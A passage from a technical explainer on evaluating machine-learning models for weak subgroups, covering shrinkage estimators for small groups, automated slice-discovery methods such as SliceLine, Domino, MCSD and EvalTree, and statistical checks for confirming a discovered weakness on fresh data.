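When a group is small, whether a model passes may depend on what testers presume before they see the data. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who accepts the model unless the data show that some group falls below the required standard, and a "pessimist", who rejects it unless the data show that every group meets the standard. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 55% in every racial group. For Black patients at Tufts, the one-sided 95% bounds on sensitivity are about 51% and 69%. Because 55% lies between these bounds, the optimist would accept the model for this group and the pessimist would reject it.

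The pessimist's rule seems right for high-stakes use, because under the optimist's rule a developer can make a bad model pass by testing fewer people from the groups it serves badly.

Himmelreich and colleagues also object to relaxing the standard itself for small groups. An influential definition of fairness by Kearns and colleagues multiplies each group's performance gap by the group's share of the population before comparing it with a limit. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of people. The weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007, which would pass a limit of 0.01. The model would pass for a group this small however badly it performed. Collecting more data on a group under-represented in the sample can also turn a pass into a fail, which gives developers a reason not to collect it.

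Under the pessimist's rule, however, a model will fail almost any demanding standard on very small groups, no matter how accurate it is. If it is right about all six patients in a group, the 95% lower bound on its accuracy is still only 61%, and testers may have no way of finding more cases soon.

### Borrowing information from similar groups

Shrinkage gives better estimates for small groups by pulling each noisy estimate towards the estimates for similar groups or the overall rate. In an invented test, a model makes 2 errors in 8 cases from one group, while its overall error rate is 6%. The group's error rate is 25%, with a Wilson interval from 7% to 59%. Even if the true rate were 6%, about 8% of groups this size would have two or more errors, so a tester with dozens of small groups should expect several like this.

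Herlihy and colleagues derive a formula for how far to pull the estimate:

shrunken rate = overall rate + [*τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*² ÷ *n*)] × (group's rate − overall rate)

*σ*² is the variance of a single result, *n* is the number of cases in the group, and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. Testers estimate *τ* by checking how much more the observed rates vary than sampling noise would explain. In the example, *σ*² is 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.056. If true rates typically differ by about 3 points, so that *τ* = 0.03, the fraction in brackets is 0.11 and the shrunken rate is 8.2%. With 200 errors in 800 cases, the group's own rate would still be 25%, but the fraction would be 0.93 and the shrunken rate 23.6%.

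Shrinkage also helps prevent false reassurance from a small sample with no errors. If the model had made no errors in the 8 cases, the formula would estimate its error rate at 5.3% instead of zero.

Three methods extend this idea by using more information about which groups resemble each other. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) uses everyone's data to fit a second statistical model, which describes how the scores of the model under test vary with demographic group, other patient details and the true outcome. Testers then use this second model to simulate many scores for each group and compute the AUC or false-positive rate from those. (This is a different Miller from the one who wrote *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.)

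Miller, Gatys and colleagues tried this on simulated heart-risk data and on real hospital readmissions. The gains were largest for small groups, and the intervals were always narrower than those from the group's own data. But when the scores depended on combinations of characteristics, a statistical model that left them out gave much less accurate AUC estimates than the group's own data did. A check on held-out data revealed the problem, and Miller, Gatys and colleagues advise using the group's own data if no model passes that check.

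Herlihy and colleagues model the error rate directly with a structured regression. It adds up an effect for each characteristic, such as being female or over 80, and an effect for each full combination of characteristics, with a penalty that pulls all the effects towards zero. If a large group has a distinctive error rate, its data can outweigh the penalty, while a small group's estimate is mostly the rate that its separate characteristics imply. To compare methods on six performance measures, they drew 20 test sets of 5,000 from 73,988 hospital admissions and treated the results on the full set as the truth. Structured regression and two simple kinds of shrinkage were all substantially more accurate than using each group's data alone, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The structured regression intervals had about the right coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

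In the same experiment, the intervals from model-based metrics contained the true value much less often than stated. Miller, Gatys and colleagues had found only slight overconfidence in their own tests. Herlihy and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but their result is still a reason to check coverage before relying on narrow intervals from a fitted model.

They also used their regression to test whether the effects of race and gender on speech recognition errors simply add together. Five commercial systems had transcribed 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence that the effect of race differed between men and women. When they first averaged the errors across each speaker's clips, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the results. The second analysis is more trustworthy because clips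 from the same speaker resemble each other.

In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) use a similar structure but choose the amount of shrinkage differently. A separate setting for each characteristic and combination of characteristics controls how much the groups can differ. They choose the settings that minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error without knowing the true rates, so they don't have to hold back part of an already small test set for tuning. On diabetes records and census data, SureMap was significantly more accurate than the competing methods, with the gains again mostly in groups with little data. On speech recordings, it performed about as well as an older shrinkage method.

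SureMap can also combine results from several organisations that use the same model. They need to share only each group's average, case count and an estimate of the variance, so hospitals could pool evidence without exchanging patient records. Khodak and colleagues tested this on an income classifier trained in California and applied to 50 other US states and territories. With a small sample from each, pooling roughly halved the typical error compared with using each group's own average. It improved the estimates in all but two of the 50 places, and adding even one other organisation's data helped.

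### Whether shrinkage can hide a bad group

All these methods make groups look more alike than their raw results do. If the true error rate in the invented group really is 25%, shrinkage will give an estimate of about 8% on average, making a dangerous weakness look minor. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is. They reply that testers must examine confidence intervals as well as the estimates.

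That reply only works if the interval allows for an unusual group. With *τ* at 3 points, the formula's 95% interval for the invented group runs from about 3% to 14%, which excludes the true rate of 25%. The interval is narrow because the calculation treats a group so different from the rest as almost impossible. If *τ* were 10 points, the estimate would be 17% and the interval would run from about 4% to 30%. Eight cases are too few to show which assumption is right, and data from the other groups can't show it either if this one is exceptional.

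Shrinkage is still useful for deciding which of many small groups to investigate first, and its estimates are closer to the truth on average. It is a weaker basis for certifying that any one group is safe. Testers should publish the raw count, 2 of 8, beside the shrunken rate, and collect more cases when the two would lead to different conclusions. If the errors could kill someone, it seems better to treat the group as untested until testers have collected those cases.

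### Reporting results by group

A useful report gives the number of cases and errors for each group, the error rate with its interval, the number of groups testers compared, and any correction they applied. It should also list the groups that were too small to assess, because readers may otherwise take a missing warning as evidence of good performance. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences in the rate of missed readmissions between their groups, but the intervals were so wide that they concluded the sample was too small, not that the groups were equal.

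Medical-device regulators ask for some of this. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state, where appropriate, how well it performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. Under that text, AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body are high-risk, but these duties had not taken effect by October 2026. In the United States, nonbinding draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, published in January 2025, recommends breaking down a device's performance by characteristics such as age, sex, race and disease severity. Neither document sets a maximum gap between groups, so manufacturers have to justify their own limits.

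## Searching for groups of cases where the model fails

Comparing known groups can only reveal a weakness in a group that somebody thought to record. Slice discovery is an automated search for weak groups that nobody labelled in advance. A program goes through test cases with known right answers and returns groups of cases, called slices, on which the model fails unusually often. The cases in a useful slice also have something in common that a person can describe. Without this requirement, the program could return all the cases the model got wrong, a slice with an error rate of 100% from which nobody learns anything.

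### Hidden groups in medical images

A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. If the test set has only the broad label, a model can do badly on one kind without anyone noticing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, and they looked for it in three collections of X-rays.

A model for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. Sensitivity was 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. These percentages imply that the model missed about 12 fractures and that about seven of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The estimate for subtle fractures is imprecise because it is based on only 38 cases and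 about four misses, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from roughly 76% to 96%.

The second model sorted X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Just 60% of the degenerative cases had originally been labeled abnormal, so the model had learned from mislabeled examples. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this weakness matters to patients, since degenerative disease is rarely an urgent finding.

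More worrying was the chest X-ray model already mentioned, which did worst on collapsed lungs without a chest drain. A radiologist noticed the pattern while looking through its mistakes. The AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, which means that doctors had already treated them. The overall figure therefore mostly described patients who were no longer in much danger. (Whether the model really relied on the drains is a separate question.)

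Both approaches take a lot of expert time. Labelling subtypes in advance finds only those the radiologist thinks of, and reading through mistakes depends on someone spotting a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also tried k-means clustering, a standard method that divides data points into *k* groups around *k* centres. They clustered the numbers that each network computes just before its final answer, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. Among the collapsed lung cases, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, so a person who looked at both would probably have noticed the difference. The clusters did not help with the bone and joint X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

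### Searching tables of recorded features

Hospital records already describe each patient in columns such as age, ward and medication, so a program can try combinations of them, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. Nine yes-or-no features give 162 slices if the search combines at most two features at a time. If it can combine any number, each feature can be "yes", "no" or left out, which gives 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682 slices for nine features and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

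*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes Slice Finder, an early system that can search in two ways. One trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the cases on whichever feature best separates failures from successes. The other starts with single features and works through their combinations. The tree is quick, but its slices can't overlap, and an early split can break up a weak group. Slice Finder also limits false discoveries, which are a risk in any comparison of many groups.

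Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, rank slices by a score that trades excess error against size:

score = *α* × (*e*ₛ ÷ *e* − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (*n* ÷ *n*ₛ − 1)

Here *e*ₛ is the error rate in the slice, *e* is the overall error rate, *n*ₛ is the number of cases in the slice and *n* is the number in the whole test set. The first part raises the score when the slice's error rate is high, and the second lowers it when the slice is small. The testers choose *α*, between 0 and 1, to set the balance between the two parts. The whole test set always scores zero.

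The table gives scores with *α* = 0.95 for an invented test of 1,000 patients.

| Slice | Patients | Failures | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 0 |
| Surgical ward | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | −0.75 |
| Night shift | 300 | 30 | 10% | 0.52 |
| Weakened immune system | 100 | 20 | 20% | 1.77 |
| Weakened immune system, night shift | 40 | 14 | 35% | 3.39 |

Suppose that four of the 40 patients in the last row are under 34 and the model failed on three of them. The model's error rate for this group is 75%, but the penalty for size brings the group's score down to −1.5.

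The program can skip most combinations because a slice can't contain more failures than any larger slice that includes it. Suppose the testers want only the highest-scoring slice and have set a minimum size of 20 patients. The surgical ward has five failures, so the highest-scoring slice possible within it would have five failures among 20 patients, for a score of 0.56. The program has already found a slice that scores 3.39, so it can skip every combination that includes the surgical ward without missing the highest-scoring slice. Sagadeeva and Boehm report that this kind of pruning, together with fast matrix calculations, makes an exact search feasible even on large datasets with many features.

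An exact search finds the slices with the best scores, but these may not be the ones that matter most. The Tufts sepsis alert missed 35 of 54 cases among patients under 34 (65%), compared with 38% overall. If testers searched the 1,049 stays with sepsis using *α* = 0.95, the under-34s would have the lowest score of the three age groups, −0.25, because they are so few. Raising *α* to 0.99 would give them the highest score, 0.51. It seems wise to search with several values of *α* when a small group could come to serious harm.

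If the testers searched all 31,951 Tufts stays together, about nine in ten failures would be false alerts, so the search would mostly return groups with many false alerts. To find groups where the model often misses sepsis, they have to search the stays with sepsis separately.

*AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a different shortcut. Its program examines the most statistically significant slices first and doesn't search within slices it has already accepted. This keeps the list short and the descriptions simple. In the invented example, though, the program could report patients with weakened immune systems and never test the night-shift patients among them, whose error rate is much higher.

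### Searching images by resemblance

Photographs and scans usually come with few or no recorded features, so most searches for groups of images where a model fails rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an image, and similar images get similar lists.

The best-known early methods date from 2020 to 2022. GEORGE reduces the tested model's embeddings to two dimensions and clusters the images within each class. Spotlight finds dense regions of the embedding space where the model has a high loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither method explains what the images in a group have in common.

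Domino, from 2022, added an automatic description. It first computes embeddings with CLIP, a separate model that places images and captions in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each one. The fit maximises the likelihood of all the images together, where

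likelihood of one image = the sum, over all groups *j*, of *P*(*j*) × *P*(*z* | *j*) × [*P*(*y* | *j*) × *P*(*ŷ* | *j*)]ᵞ

Here *P*(*j*) is the group's share of the images, *z* is the image's embedding, *y* is its correct label and *ŷ* is the model's prediction. The exponent *γ* determines how much the labels and predictions count. If *γ* is zero, the groups contain images that look alike, whether or not the model got them right. If it is very large, all the missed cases of a disease may end up in one group, with no visible feature in common. A value in between gives groups of images that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way. In the last step, Domino finds the phrases whose CLIP embeddings lie closest to each group.

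### Tests on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers test these methods on weaknesses they have planted. Dcbench, the benchmark that came with Domino, has 886 public settings, each with an image classifier and a slice on which the classifier is known to do badly. In some settings, two traits that don't have to occur together were correlated in the training data. In others, the slice was rare in the training data or many of its labels were wrong. The usual measure is precision at 10, which is the share of planted-slice images among the ten images that a method most confidently assigns to a discovered slice.

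*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, MCSD, with Spotlight, Domino and another clustering method, PlaneSpot. The figures are precision at 10.

| | Misleading correlation | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

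Domino did much better than Spotlight on rare slices but only slightly better on misleading correlations. Even with MCSD, usually only four to six of the ten images shown to a tester belong to the planted slice, and the tester may well fail to see what those images have in common.

### Methods since Domino

MCSD builds coherence directly into the search. It links each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and looks for a set of images that maximises

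total loss + *λ* × number of links within the set

where *λ* sets how much coherence counts. The testers fix the maximum size of the set in advance. To find a second slice, they remove the first and run the search again. Because MCSD uses only the loss, it also works for tasks such as object detection, where Domino doesn't apply.

Yu and colleagues tried MCSD on several real tasks. One model had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. It was right on 76.4% of blond people overall but only 33.8% of the slice that MCSD found, where the sample images all showed men. A driving system detected pedestrians with an average precision (a standard detection score) of 71.4% overall but 53.8% in the discovered slice, where the sample images were all taken at night. Both patterns are plausible and easy to act on. The result for chest X-rays of ill patients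 is less useful. Accuracy was 45.5% overall and 31.5% in the slice, but the sample images shared only a frontal view, which is how most chest X-rays are taken.

MCSD also found the most coherent slices in each of these tasks by Yu and colleagues' own measure, the average number of links per image. This is weak evidence for MCSD, because its search maximises the number of links. The results on planted slices are more convincing.

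Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, asked whether slice discovery finds larger differences in accuracy on medical images than comparing recorded groups does. They chose a version of Domino that does not use the correct labels, so that a hospital could also sort new, unlabelled images into the groups. They formed 15 groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. In the first test, they added two kinds of artificial mark to chest X-rays, each linked to the disease in the training data, and treated only one kind as known. The discovered groups revealed a larger gap caused by the other mark, which comparing images with and without the known mark had missed.

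They then looked at real weaknesses in a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 22,281 chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes such as age, sex and other illnesses. Discovery consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were near 90%. No group defined by a recorded attribute had accuracy that low. The discovered groups didn't match age, sex or ethnicity, so a demographic comparison would probably have missed them.

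In a second dataset, of skin lesions, one discovered group had 721 benign lesions, 17 malignant ones and an accuracy of 5%. About 700 of the 738 answers were wrong, and at most 17 of those can be missed cancers, so the model must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. The grouping gave heavy weight to the model's predictions, so it may largely have gathered lesions that the model had called malignant. Accuracy in such a group is almost the same as positive predictive value, which tends to be low when a disease is rare. This suggests that the failure is less serious than the 5% implies. Comparing that figure with accuracy in groups based on age or sex isn't quite fair either, because those groups also include lesions that the model called benign. However, the discovered groups tended to share visual features such as colour and size, so they reflected more than the model's predictions.

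Slice discovery has also spread to segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour pixel by pixel. *SEG4SEG* (Weng, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible causes of systematic segmentation errors into categories, then tests adapted discovery methods on four kinds of planted failure and two real ones, against explicit success criteria. It concludes that the methods can identify systematic errors without anyone labelling the groups by hand.

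### Making slices easier to describe

A slice of similar-looking images may have no obvious description. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) examined a model that correctly recognised a person in 94.4% of CelebA photographs, all of which showed one. Using the recorded attributes, they found that it often failed on people wearing hats. The worst slice found by Domino contained 64% of the model's errors and overlapped little with the weakest groups defined by attributes. Domino's descriptions were too general to tell a developer which images to collect. The worst slice found by Spotlight had an error rate of 92% but came with no description.

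Gannamaneni and colleagues instead start with a list of conditions that safety experts care about. They have CLIP label every image for each condition, then run SliceLine on the resulting table, so every slice has a description from the start. But CLIP mislabels some images, which dilutes the weak groups. It labelled 7,393 images as women in hats when there were only 2,947, and the tested model's error rate on the group CLIP labelled was 38%, compared with 69% on the true group.

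To correct for this, people check 60 images for each attribute to estimate how often CLIP's labels are right. The correction then works much like the one for an imperfect judge, except that it uses the share of CLIP's labels that are right instead of sensitivity and specificity:

corrected error rate = (*e*₁*p*₀ − *e*₀(1 − *p*₁)) ÷ (*p*₁ + *p*₀ − 1)

where *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the error rates among images that CLIP labels as having and lacking the attribute, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of those labels that are right. For women in hats, it raised the estimate from 38% to 61%. For people in hats without beards, it overshot, giving 69% when the true rate was 51%. The formula assumes that the model under test fails equally often on images that CLIP labels rightly and wrongly, which isn't always so. Gannamaneni and colleagues prefer an overestimate to an underestimate on safety grounds, which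 is reasonable when someone will check the slice anyway.

CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, uses a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts a person would understand, such as a bird's size or the background of a photograph, and then bases its answer only on those predictions. Changing one predicted concept and recomputing the answer shows how much the answer depends on that concept. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts that most affect the answer on misclassified images. It then groups those images by the model's predictions for these concepts and describes each group by the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

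On four datasets with planted or well-known weaknesses, CB-SLICE had a precision at 10 of between 78% and 100%. On the same models, Domino scored between 41% and 86%, and Spotlight never exceeded 20%. But every dataset's list of concepts included the ones that defined the weak groups, such as a water background or blond hair. CB-SLICE wouldn't have that advantage in a hospital where nobody knows which concepts matter. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy concept labels may make it less effective.

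One of their examples shows why the extra detail is useful. Researchers have long known that models trained on the Waterbirds dataset tend to mistake land birds for water birds when the background is water. Yet this model classified about 80% of such images correctly. In one slice of its errors, it had also misjudged the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. Size and background together explain these errors better than background alone.

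CB-SLICE groups only the images that the model got wrong. A slice therefore shows what some errors have in common, but not how often the model fails on such cases. If most of the errors involve medium-sized birds, that may be because most birds are medium-sized. To find the failure rate, testers have to count how many cases in the full test set fit the description and how many of those the model got wrong.

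### Weaknesses of language models

*EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the questions of a language-model benchmark in a tree of capabilities. A language model first writes a short description of the skill each question requires, and an embedding model turns the descriptions into embeddings. K-means then divides the questions into clusters and keeps dividing those clusters until it reaches single questions. Finally, a language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

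To find weaknesses, the program works down from the top, testing whether accuracy on each branch is significantly below a threshold that the user chooses. It reports a branch only if all the sub-branches large enough to test are weak too. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model answers 22 of 50 questions about medicines correctly. If its true accuracy were 60%, it would do this badly only about 1.6% of the time. The branch has two sub-branches: side effects, where the model got 15 of 25 correct, and doses for children, where it got 7 of 25. Accuracy on side effects is exactly at the threshold, so the program doesn't report medicines as a weakness. It moves down a level and reports doses for children, where a model with a true accuracy of 60% would do this badly only about 0.1% of the time.

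The list of reported branches is called a weakness profile. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes. Zeng and colleagues planted ten weaknesses in simulated results on MATH and on a set of real user conversations. At most profile lengths, EvalTree recovered them better than either of two rival methods did at any length. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, EvalTree used language models about a twentieth as much as one rival and an eighth as much as the other.

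EvalTree builds the tree without looking at any model's results. This makes it less likely than error-driven clustering to create groups that look weak by chance, and testers can use one tree for many models. But it can only find weaknesses that follow subject or skill. If a model fails whenever a question is long or contains a double negative, those failures will be scattered across the tree. Zeng and colleagues also don't correct for the number of branches they test. They suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold, which is rather vague advice for a high-stakes test.

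A model can also score poorly on a branch because the grading is flawed. In Chatbot Arena votes, two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 in one branch. Many of the conversations in that branch contained toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compare two models by the probability each assigns to every word in a large collection of ordinary text, given the words before it. They join each word's two probabilities to an embedding of the word in its context, giving a list of 770 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a kind of neural network, then learns 3,000 features and describes each list as a combination of a few of them. Tjuatja and Neubig keep the features where the models' typical probabilities differ clearly, and another language model describes the words that activate each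 feature most strongly.

BehaviorBox compared models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families on about 80 million words. The chat version of the smaller Llama model was much worse than the original at predicting the text overall, but 17 of the 26 differences BehaviorBox found favoured the chat version, many of them in narrative style and web markup. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost identical overall scores, yet those comparisons produced the most differences. Some differences also appeared in text the models generated. When each of the larger models generated 500 texts, six of eight predicted differences in how often they used particular words or symbols were statistically significant.

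BehaviorBox's main drawback for high-stakes use is that it measures how well a model predicts text, not whether its answers are right or safe. It could show that an update has changed how well a model predicts drug names, but testers would still have to ask the model about drugs to check its answers. BehaviorBox also needs the probability the model assigns to every word in a text, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide.

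### Choosing a method

The right method depends first on what kind of data the testers have and how much they already know about each case.

| What the testers have | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A table of recorded features | SliceLine | Finds only combinations of those features |
| Images and a list of conditions that matter | CLIP labels, then SliceLine | Wrong labels dilute weak groups |
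| Images and no such list | MCSD or Domino | Someone has to work out what the images share |
| Images with detailed concept labels | CB-SLICE | Explains the errors of a concept bottleneck model, which may not be the model in use |
| Questions marked right or wrong | EvalTree | Misses weaknesses that cut across subjects |
| Text and word probabilities from two models | BehaviorBox | Says little about correctness or harm |

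Using two of these methods is often sensible. A hospital with scans and patient records could run SliceLine on the records and MCSD on the scans, since Bissoto and colleagues' study suggests that the weakest groups of images may not match anything in the records. Published scores are a poor guide to which method is best, because in most of these comparisons the researchers' own method scored highest and the other methods' results varied a lot. For example, GEORGE's precision at 10 was 84% on one of Konforti and colleagues' datasets and 18% on another.

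The choice also depends on how much work a false lead creates. Checking all 162 combinations of up to two out of nine yes-or-no features at the 5% level would produce about eight false leads even if the model worked equally well for everyone. Allowing three features at a time raises the number of combinations to 834 and the expected false leads to about 42. If an engineer can check a lead by looking at images for ten minutes, the wider search is reasonable. If each lead means recruiting more patients or paying a specialist to relabel scans, it is better to combine fewer features, set a larger minimum size and follow up only the strongest results.

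None of these methods works well when there are very few failures. The hip fracture model missed only about a dozen fractures, so a radiologist can look at every one in an afternoon and will probably learn more that way than from a clustering program.

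## Checking that a discovered weakness is real

The worst slice in a search usually looks worse than it is, because chance helped make it rank worst. Suppose that a test set divides into 200 independent slices of 50 cases each, and that the model's true error rate is 10% in every slice. The average slice will contain five failures, but some will contain more by chance. In about two thirds of such test sets, the worst slice will contain 11 or 12 failures, an error rate of 22% or 24%.

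An ordinary confidence interval won't reveal the problem. For 12 failures in 50 cases, Wilson's 95% interval runs from 14% to 37%, which excludes the true rate. Such an interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time when testers choose the slice before seeing the results, but they chose this one because its result was extreme. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the bias tends to be worst when many candidates are close together, as they are here. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers search a trial for patients whom a treatment harms or helps unusually.

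The apparent weakness will probably disappear in data the testers have not yet used. If they collect another 50 cases from the worst slice, they should expect five failures, as in any other slice, and the chance of seeing 11 or more again is below 1%. The ordinary interval is valid for the new cases because the testers did not use them to choose the slice.

Testers who can't get new data can widen the interval to allow for all 200 slices. A Bonferroni correction gives an interval of about 9% to 50%, which includes the true rate but is too wide to be very useful. Zrnic and Fithian's method gives a narrower interval when the worst slice is much worse than the others. Neither correction suits a program like Domino, which builds its slices partly from the model's errors, because there is no fixed list of candidates to correct for.

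Chance can also hide a real weakness. If one of the 200 slices had a true error rate of 20%, it would have the highest measured error rate, with no ties, only about a quarter of the time. Testers should therefore follow up several of the slices with the highest measured rates.

### Confirming the weakness on fresh cases

Testers should start by writing a description precise enough for two people to agree on whether a new case fits it. "Patients taking immunosuppressants who arrived between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m." is precise enough, but "frail patients at busy times" is not. They should also decide how large a gap would matter. If they change the description after seeing the new results, they need another fresh sample.

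Next, the testers collect new cases that fit the description, or use ones they set aside before the search. Whoever decides which cases fit should not see the model's answers, because they may be tempted to include a doubtful case when the model got it wrong. The testers then estimate the error rate on these cases, with an interval, and compare it with the rate for similar cases outside the slice.

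In the invented search described earlier, the model failed on 14 of 40 night-shift patients with weakened immune systems (35%) and on 6 of 60 such patients at other times (10%). Suppose the testers collect 200 new patients of each kind and find 40 failures at night and 20 at other times. The error rate at night is then 20% (interval 15% to 26%) and the gap is 10 points (interval 3 to 17), so the weakness is real but smaller than it looked. Both groups had weakened immune systems. Comparing the night-shift group with all other patients would have mixed the effect of the night shift with that of a weakened immune system.

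Testers who use a separate sample to confirm five descriptions need to correct for only five comparisons, however many slices the program searched. This is much more efficient than correcting for the whole search.

### How people interpret slices

When a program returns a set of images without a description, someone has to work out what the images have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning could do this. The model had to detect objects in everyday photographs, and the study used airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

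Each participant saw 12 slices, represented by 20 images each. Some slices came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors, which served as a baseline. For each slice, participants described one group they thought the model did badly on, marked the images that fit the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each of the 60 slices, giving 180 descriptions.

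Johnson and colleagues then looked for other images that fitted each description, and found at least 15 such images for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. By this standard, 70 of the 136 descriptions (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

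People often drew different conclusions from the same images. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three disagreed on 30%. It therefore seems sensible to have several people describe a slice independently and to test each distinct description.

A description that fitted most of the images was also no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs pick out the errors within a group and leave out the successes. For example, suppose a model misses the giraffe in 40 of 400 photographs of giraffes with zebras. A program could return 20 of those 40 as a slice. "Giraffes with zebras" would fit every image in the slice, even though the model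 succeeds on 90% of such photographs.

The way images are found to check a description can bias the result. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank photographs by their similarity to each description, then kept up to 40 that fitted. CLIP tends to favour clear, typical views. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the photographs containing it. They therefore used CLIP to select the comparison sample too. When they compared against all photographs of the object, the share of correct descriptions fell from 51% to 37%. When they also changed how CLIP ranked the images, it rose to 68%. Domino did best each time, but the absolute figures are uncertain. The images also came from the test set that the programs had searched, so the check was not fully independent.

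Reading a random sample of cases and keeping every one that fits the description avoids the retrieval bias, but it takes much longer when few cases fit.

### Repeating the search on different data

A real weakness should turn up again in other data. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) developed a decision tree that finds groups of patients for whom a model's predictions are unusually poor. They applied it to 30,510 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I, an early-1990s trial of clot-dissolving drugs. They used 20% of the data to fit six models that predict death within 30 days, 60% to search for groups, and the remaining 20% to check those groups.

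The six models performed similarly overall, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82, but the trees identified large groups with inaccurate predictions. One model underestimated the risk for a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States whose chest pain took more than an hour to ease and who had no earlier cardiovascular disease. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class, a grading of heart failure after a heart attack, appeared repeatedly in the trees for different models and performance measures. This suggests that the models share weaknesses, but all the trees used the same patients, so the same chance patterns could appear in each tree.

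The check on the remaining 20% is therefore more important. The estimates for each group in the search data correlated strongly with those in the test data. A minimum group size of 50 gave a good balance between stable results and keeping enough groups. However, a high correlation shows only that the groups' relative results were similar. It would be perfect even if every gap had halved in the test data. Neher and Wolfson call the estimates from the search exploratory, and testers should quote the test-set figures instead.

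A search can also detect a real weakness and describe it wrongly. In simulations with 1,000 patients and no weakness, the tree flagged one 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With a severe weakness that depended on two characteristics and their combination, it flagged a weakness 94% of the time and identified at least one of the two characteristics 92% of the time, but it identified the combination only 29% of the time.

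One way to check a description is to repeat the search on several random halves of the data and apply the resulting descriptions to the same patients. Descriptions that sound different may select mostly the same patients, so comparing the patients selected is better than comparing the wording. If 60 patients fit both of two descriptions and 120 fit at least one, the overlap is 50%.

### Ruling out other explanations

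A gap can persist in fresh data even when the model is not at fault. For instance, if the same flawed process labels the new cases, wrong labels will reproduce the gap. Experts should therefore relabel a random sample from inside and outside the slice, because rechecking only the apparent failures can lower the measured error rate but never raise it.

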